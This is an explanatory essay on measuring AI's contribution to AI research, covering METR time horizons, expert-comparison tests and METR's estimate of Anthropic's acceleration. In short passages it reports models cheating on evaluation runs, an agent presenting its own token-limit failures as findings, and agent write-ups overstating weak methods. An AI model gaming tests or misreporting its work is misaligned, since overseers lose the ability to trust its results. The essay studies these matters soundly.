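For comparison, 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

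*Experiment efficiency* is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the model's efficiency is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. A value below 1 means the model needed more compute than the expert. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score.

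Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for all models barely changes the result. The interval is wide mainly because a model's efficiency often varies enormously between tasks. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that was 8 times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would get √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

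The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets their average attempt against the best human one. The models' attempts were also far cheaper. One by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Separating the models from the coding didn't seem to hold them back, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote and ran the code itself.

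### Why efficiency can grow faster than results

The experiment efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. But their scores after the full 40 hours have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Both can be true because progress on a task usually slows down. Take a scale on which the starting solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1. Suppose the expert reaches 0.4 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10 hours and 1 after the full 40. Three successive models each use all 40 hours:

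| | Final score | Hours the expert needed for that score | Experiment efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Third model | 1 | 40 | 1 |

From the first model to the second, score and efficiency both double. From the second to the third, the score rises by only a quarter, but efficiency quadruples because the expert needed 30 more hours for that last improvement. If scores double every 14.6 months throughout, the first step takes 14.6 months and the second less than five. Efficiency would then double every 14.6 months during the first step and about every 2.4 months during the second. These rates are close to the two that Jaffe and Sherburn found, although scores in this example improve at a constant rate.

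The doubling time may have fallen to three months because models reached the level at which experts' own progress slows, not because their judgment suddenly began to improve faster. The gain in efficiency is still valuable to a company with too few chips, because a researcher who gets the same result in half the time frees the chip for other work. But it is no reason to expect results to become twice as good every three months. The fast trend covers less than a year of new models, though if it held inside AI companies, it would bring some forecasts of very capable AI forward by more than a year.

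### How the models worked

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

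The models also seem to depend on having a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring rule, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring rule, so 0.54 also understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with an expert who lacked it. But Ines often has to devise her own measure too, and in work like hers the models' lead over experts might be smaller, or gone.

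A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score will stay the same and the limit set by random noise. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it in about 2030, which is much slower progress than a doubling every three months.

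More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval for that figure includes 1, which would mean no gain.

None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The more efficient attempts mostly combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so the models were no different from people in this respect. About 92% of the experts' submissions tuned or combined existing methods, and the rest modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new, or the tasks may not require it.

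### Anthropic's tests of Claude's judgment

Anthropic has tested Claude's judgment on real research. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

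Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison was unfair to its researchers, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose two researchers, Ines and Tomas, have equally good judgment, and each makes a poor choice in one decision out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, Tomas would have chosen better in 90% of the cases where Ines chose poorly. In practice the figure would be lower, since decisions that Ines gets wrong are probably hard for Tomas too. Even so, Claude's score of 64% doesn't show that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

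The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models faced the same kind of selected moments. But it is only about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples, and a Claude judge might prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

Anthropic has also let agents run a safety research project. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, shared findings with each other and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

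Two people working 40 hours each spend 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, those 80 hours would cost $12,000, not counting computing, so the difference in cost was probably much smaller than the difference in hours. It matters more that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, because judging which small-scale results will hold up at full scale is a large part of a researcher's job at an AI company.

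A later study had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, out of a model. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not help. But public benchmarks already existed for these behaviors, and each training run took only about half an hour, so the agents again had quick and clear feedback.

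### Research without an automatic score

Agents look much less capable when people judge the finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task taken from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models recycled known ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

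An agent can badly misread its own experiment. In a pilot from an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Agents can also mislead people about results they do understand. In Epoch's test of inventing a training method, Owen and Bye found that both models' write-ups described their methods in detail, though the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on.

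No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, models will keep failing the ones that remain, however many others they can do. The 11 tasks in the October round also ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so only some resemble AI R&D.

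MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test closer to AI R&D, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The papers' researchers then graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. For example, they misjudged what was good enough to publish and were bad at abandoning approaches that didn't work. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been strict because they already had their own answers, but with scores this low there is little doubt that the agents failed on these two projects.

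*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with its own ideas. It wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference, but the bar was low because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

### Similar ideas, better testing

None of the 153 attempts at the speedrun in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, although the agents had no internet access. The contest can produce new methods, since Muon began there as a human entry.

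Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best models tested them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single unlucky run, or mistook the effects of their own bugs for a failure of the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

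Prime Intellect also gave the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate, and most of these attempts ranked near the top.

This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But the speedrun's rules mentioned random variation and required eight runs to confirm a record, which probably prompted the agents to think about luck. If so, models can handle noisy results well but don't yet do it reliably without a reminder.

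Better tools may fix some of the other weaknesses. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that agents tend to get stuck on similar ideas, and that extra computing often doesn't get them unstuck. The remedy was to split an attempt into several at regular intervals, each with the files produced so far but an empty conversation history, and to continue from whichever did best. On 13 long tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single uninterrupted attempt with the same amount of computing. Tests that run an agent in one long session may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

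### Choosing problems and waiting for answers

People had chosen the problem in all the tests where agents beat experts. The most direct comparison of how well models choose problems is *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A leading researcher's published questions are hard to improve on, and the result may not apply to AI R&D, but it fits what Anthropic reports about Claude.

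Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress without this ability. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. People could focus on setting directions while Claude did nearly everything else. This is plausible, but research would not be fully automated if it still relied on people to set its direction.

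TasteVal also leaves out slow and expensive experiments. Scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes, and everything runs on one chip. Ines might wait weeks to learn whether a change has helped a large model, so she gets few chances to correct a bad decision. She also has to coordinate with colleagues who are running their own experiments, whereas TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time.

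An AI company could test part of this at little extra cost by asking models and its own researchers to predict the results of large training runs before the runs start. Skill at choosing problems would be much harder to test, because nobody learns what the projects the company turned down would have produced.

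## What does the growing length of tasks that AI can complete show?

Most tests of research judgment are too new to show a long trend. The longest record of what AI can do alone comes from METR, which rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown from seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026, and forecasters have often extended this trend to guess when AI could take over research.

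### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks and software that scores every attempt. One of the easiest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

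METR first hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The model then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, it now gets six attempts at each, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

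odds of success = (time horizon ÷ human time)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and k sets how steeply they fall. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

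This model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this model might finish a four-hour task in under an hour. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace half the time. "Serial" means that the work can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task when each fix reveals a new problem.

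A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length can solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks belong to which group can get much more from a model than you'd expect from a 50% success rate.

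### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, could do tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. They found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and may have grown faster since 2024. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

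METR extended the curve in its update of November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate fits the older figures, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, and 20 months passed between the two publications. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would now be about six hours.

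This was faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these forecasts were much too conservative.

The doublings may not all have been equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for a single steady trend since 2019, but it can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed this easier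 range by then.

### Why the measure is failing at the top

The estimates became much less certain as horizons grew. The table shows three of them, as reported by METR, Cotra and the website Tokenfeed.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

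The interval for Opus 4.5 includes the central estimates for both later models. The ranking is more certain than this overlap suggests, because all the models were tested on the same tasks, so a bad selection would distort their results in similar ways. But the estimates are very imprecise. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

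The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five were very long. Suppose a model attempts five tasks that each take a person 20 hours. With a k of 1, the formula implies a horizon of about 13 hours if the model solves two of them and 30 hours if it solves three. In practice, results on shorter tasks reduce such jumps, but they reveal little about a model's limit once it solves almost all of those tasks. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the older collection, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered at the time. It also argued that a company could raise its score by training on the same types of task.

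Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to time people doing them. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks longer than about a minute succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts. If each attempt lasted the full 40 hours, the task would cost $36,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid developers in its first trial. METR more often relies on estimated times for its long tasks, as Cotra points out. The November update added tasks with far longer estimated times, so the working-week figure probably depends on estimates even more than earlier figures did.

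Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the curve shows.

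### Tidy tasks and unreliable success

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR largely accepts this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring rule, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

To see whether this undermines the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and again found roughly exponential growth, from very different starting levels. These results make it less likely that the trend is limited to tidy software tasks, but they don't show that it holds for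 work that can't be scored automatically.

METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. On SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing bugs in real projects, maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks requiring judgment in the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI R&D, so a model can have a time horizon of a week and still be no help with some of the work it would have to do to automate AI research.

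Another objection is that succeeding half the time isn't good enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates that the best public models in February and March 2026 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR replies that the two horizons grow at very similar rates. If both double every 3.6 months, the eightfold gap means the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In the worked example above, the 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes.

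Reliability matters more when mistakes are more serious. If a script fails its tests, Ines can throw it away and ask for another. A subtle error in a month-long training run would do far more damage, and she might not notice it until the end. METR judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Reviewers can correct the ones they catch, but any they miss make the time horizon look longer than it is.

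### How developers slowed down while horizons grew

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes seems hard to reconcile with METR's 2025 trial, in which such models slowed developers down on tasks that mostly took less than two hours.

Much of the explanation is that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code. On problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 50 minutes would take a maintainer only 3 to 10 minutes. The developers in the trial knew their code well, so they were more like the maintainers.

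Failed attempts also take time. Suppose Ines knows her code well and could do a task in an hour, while a newcomer would need ten. She tries AI first, which costs her 15 minutes of writing instructions and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the AI fails. Using the same formula with a k of 1:

| Model's time horizon | Chance of success | Ines's average time | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
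| 50 minutes | 8% | 70 minutes | 0.85 |
| 5 hours | 33% | 55 minutes | 1.1 |
| 12 hours | 55% | 42 minutes | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 80% | 27 minutes | 2.2 |

The first speedup is close to the trial's 0.84 only by chance, since the 15 minutes and the ten hours are invented. But the example shows how AI can slow an expert down even when it does well on tests, and why a large increase in the horizon can bring a much smaller increase in speed. From the first row to the last, the horizon grows 48-fold and Ines's speed only 2.6-fold. A model that never failed would make her only four times as fast, because she would still spend 15 minutes on instructions and checks. She could do better than this by giving AI only the tasks it handles well, or by reusing parts of its failed attempts.

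The difference between experts and newcomers may also explain part of a gap that critics have found between extrapolated horizons and AI companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index of benchmark results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies internal figures of only about 12 and 9 minutes. If the internal figures measure how long tasks take the companies' own experts, the extrapolated horizons would be expected to be 5 to 18 times as long. For OpenAI, that leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times. Messier work could plausibly explain the remaining gap, and the extrapolation itself may be off.

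Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference between experts and newcomers can't explain the slower growth. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern continues, METR's curve will overstate how quickly AI is taking over real research.

### How long a horizon would automated research require?

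Forecasters who rely on time horizons need a task length at which AI could do the research itself, but they have not agreed on one. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone for automating many software tasks, which is less than automating research. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes the wide range of targets in AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and suggests comparing AI with people instead. AI would reach human level when it was at least as reliable as people at every task length. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff and accounts for people often failing at long tasks too. But it requires even more human attempts at long tasks, which METR already struggles to collect.

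The choice of target makes an enormous difference. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the waiting times would be:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year of work | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten years of work | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Requiring 80% success would add most of another year at the faster rate. Models could meet any of these targets and still fail to automate research if they chose poor problems or designed evaluations that nobody wanted.

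Some recent forecasts do not extend the time-horizon curve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead used five simple methods to estimate when a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team. The inputs include research judgment, the speedups staff report and the share of Anthropic's R&D work at each level of automation.

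## Is AI progress itself speeding up, and is AI the cause?

A company can lengthen its models' time horizon by buying more chips, without its research getting faster. To show that AI is speeding up research, someone has to compare how quickly a company's models are improving with how quickly they improved before, and work out why the rate changed. METR tried to do both in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

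### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, including data on unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models, but it learned when each became available to most employees, which let it place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

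Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say which kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is plausible, since a record of which methods worked best would be very useful to a competitor, but the public still has to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

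METR's independence therefore matters a lot. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work but did not pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

The hidden evidence probably doesn't settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

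### How many benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark distinguishes well between models only for a short time, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score close to 100% on easy ones. To measure progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks.

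The method comes from the statistics of exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model one point above it should score 73%, and one two points above it 88%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, because any benchmark with a known difficulty says something about the models that took it.

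The index's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch's published scale in November 2025, but that does not make it 54% better than a model that scored 100. METR needed the index to measure the number of points gained per year.

### The estimate

In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis move the estimate further.

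| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

The overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

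Every estimate in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before. The size of the speedup is far less certain, and at 1.1 it would hardly matter. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, which counts somewhat in METR's favor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

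### What a point on the index is worth

"Twice as fast" means little unless a point of capability gained in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024, which the formula assumes. Suppose a model scores 27% on a benchmark, the next year's model scores 50%, and the one after that scores 88%. The formula's S-shaped curve counts the first gain as 1 point and the second as 2, so by its measure progress has become twice as fast. Other S-shaped curves could also connect capability to scores, and they give different ratios between the two gains.

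| Shape of the curve | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (the formula above) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lopsided, reaching 100% quickly | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Lopsided, reaching 100% slowly | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

(The lopsided curves are the complementary log-log and the log-log. The ratios use unrounded gains.)

The models and their scores are the same in every row. Even hundreds of benchmarks don't show very clearly which scale is right. METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

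Time horizons offer a partial check because they use a different unit. Their doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, also roughly a twofold acceleration. But they are based on similar tasks and the same kind of curve, so a flaw in one measure could easily affect the other. Much of their acceleration also seems to have come earlier than Anthropic's.

Training compute would be a more meaningful unit. If a year's improvements in method save as much compute as two years' improvements used to, software efficiency is growing twice as fast, whatever happens to benchmark scores. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress probably come closest to measuring this, but it redacted them.

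### A faster pace or a single jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. A one-time jump and a lasting change of pace can look alike at first. Suppose a company's score used to rise 15 points a year and has just risen 30. The score should rise another 30 points next year if the pace has doubled, but only 15 if the extra 15 points came from a one-time jump.

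With so few models, the two are almost impossible to tell apart. When Anthropic first looked for a change in the trend that April, it found a 1.86-fold acceleration if it put the break at Opus 4.5, and a 4.28-fold acceleration if it put the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, Todd thought Mythos might be a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run.

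Later models have made it much less likely that the speedup was only a one-time jump. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Those models also raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

A jump could still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the points quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which suggests to dprkay that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double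 the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

This is only one commenter's analysis of a published graph, and METR saw much more data. But outsiders can't rule out a mixture of the two, in which case 1.9 would be higher than the pace Anthropic can sustain.

### Bigger models and reinforcement learning

METR, which saw the internal figures, says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It is unlikely to be badly wrong about this, since compute is one of the easier inputs to count. Larger training runs had been an obvious possible explanation. Todd noted that Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. If Anthropic had scaled up its models faster than usual, it could have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

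The statement does not rule out compute as part of the explanation, though. It may mean that Mythos was on Anthropic's long-run trend for training compute while the smaller models around it were below the trend. Mythos would then stand out from those models because of its size, even though compute growth had not sped up overall.

Reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speedup. It trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Around 2024, companies began using it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused that acceleration.

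After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the earlier acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about 2, so the best models in the industry are not improving four times as fast as in 2023. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration couldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier.

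This explanation fits the public data well. It also makes the fact that the faster pace has lasted weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, without much help from AI.

However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if the company did not expand this training substantially until later. METR also had Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI causes most of the current acceleration. It may have had good reasons, but Anthropic redacted them. One Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed favored a different cause, identified in the published quotation only as a "redacted non-AI factor". This factor could be reinforcement learning or something else.

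### Tuning to benchmarks

A company can also raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. If Anthropic had started to do more of this in late 2025, its index would have risen faster than its models' real abilities.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the estimate is 1.4 with all developers' models but 1.9 with only Anthropic's. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making its later progress look faster than it was, in which case the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including their models distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

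The measured speedup also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but at about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. Coding and agent tasks are arguably more relevant to AI R&D, so this difference doesn't make Anthropic's index wrong. But a speedup concentrated in a few skills is narrower than a general one, and Epoch AI cautioned that the 2024 speedup may not have extended to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR likewise considers the link between Anthropic's benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain, and notes that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

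### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

One measure avoids benchmarks altogether. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and only afterwards through reinforcement learning and other refinements. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

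This quantity is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on November 22 that AI companies use it as a common measure. He also published OpenAI's own figures, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

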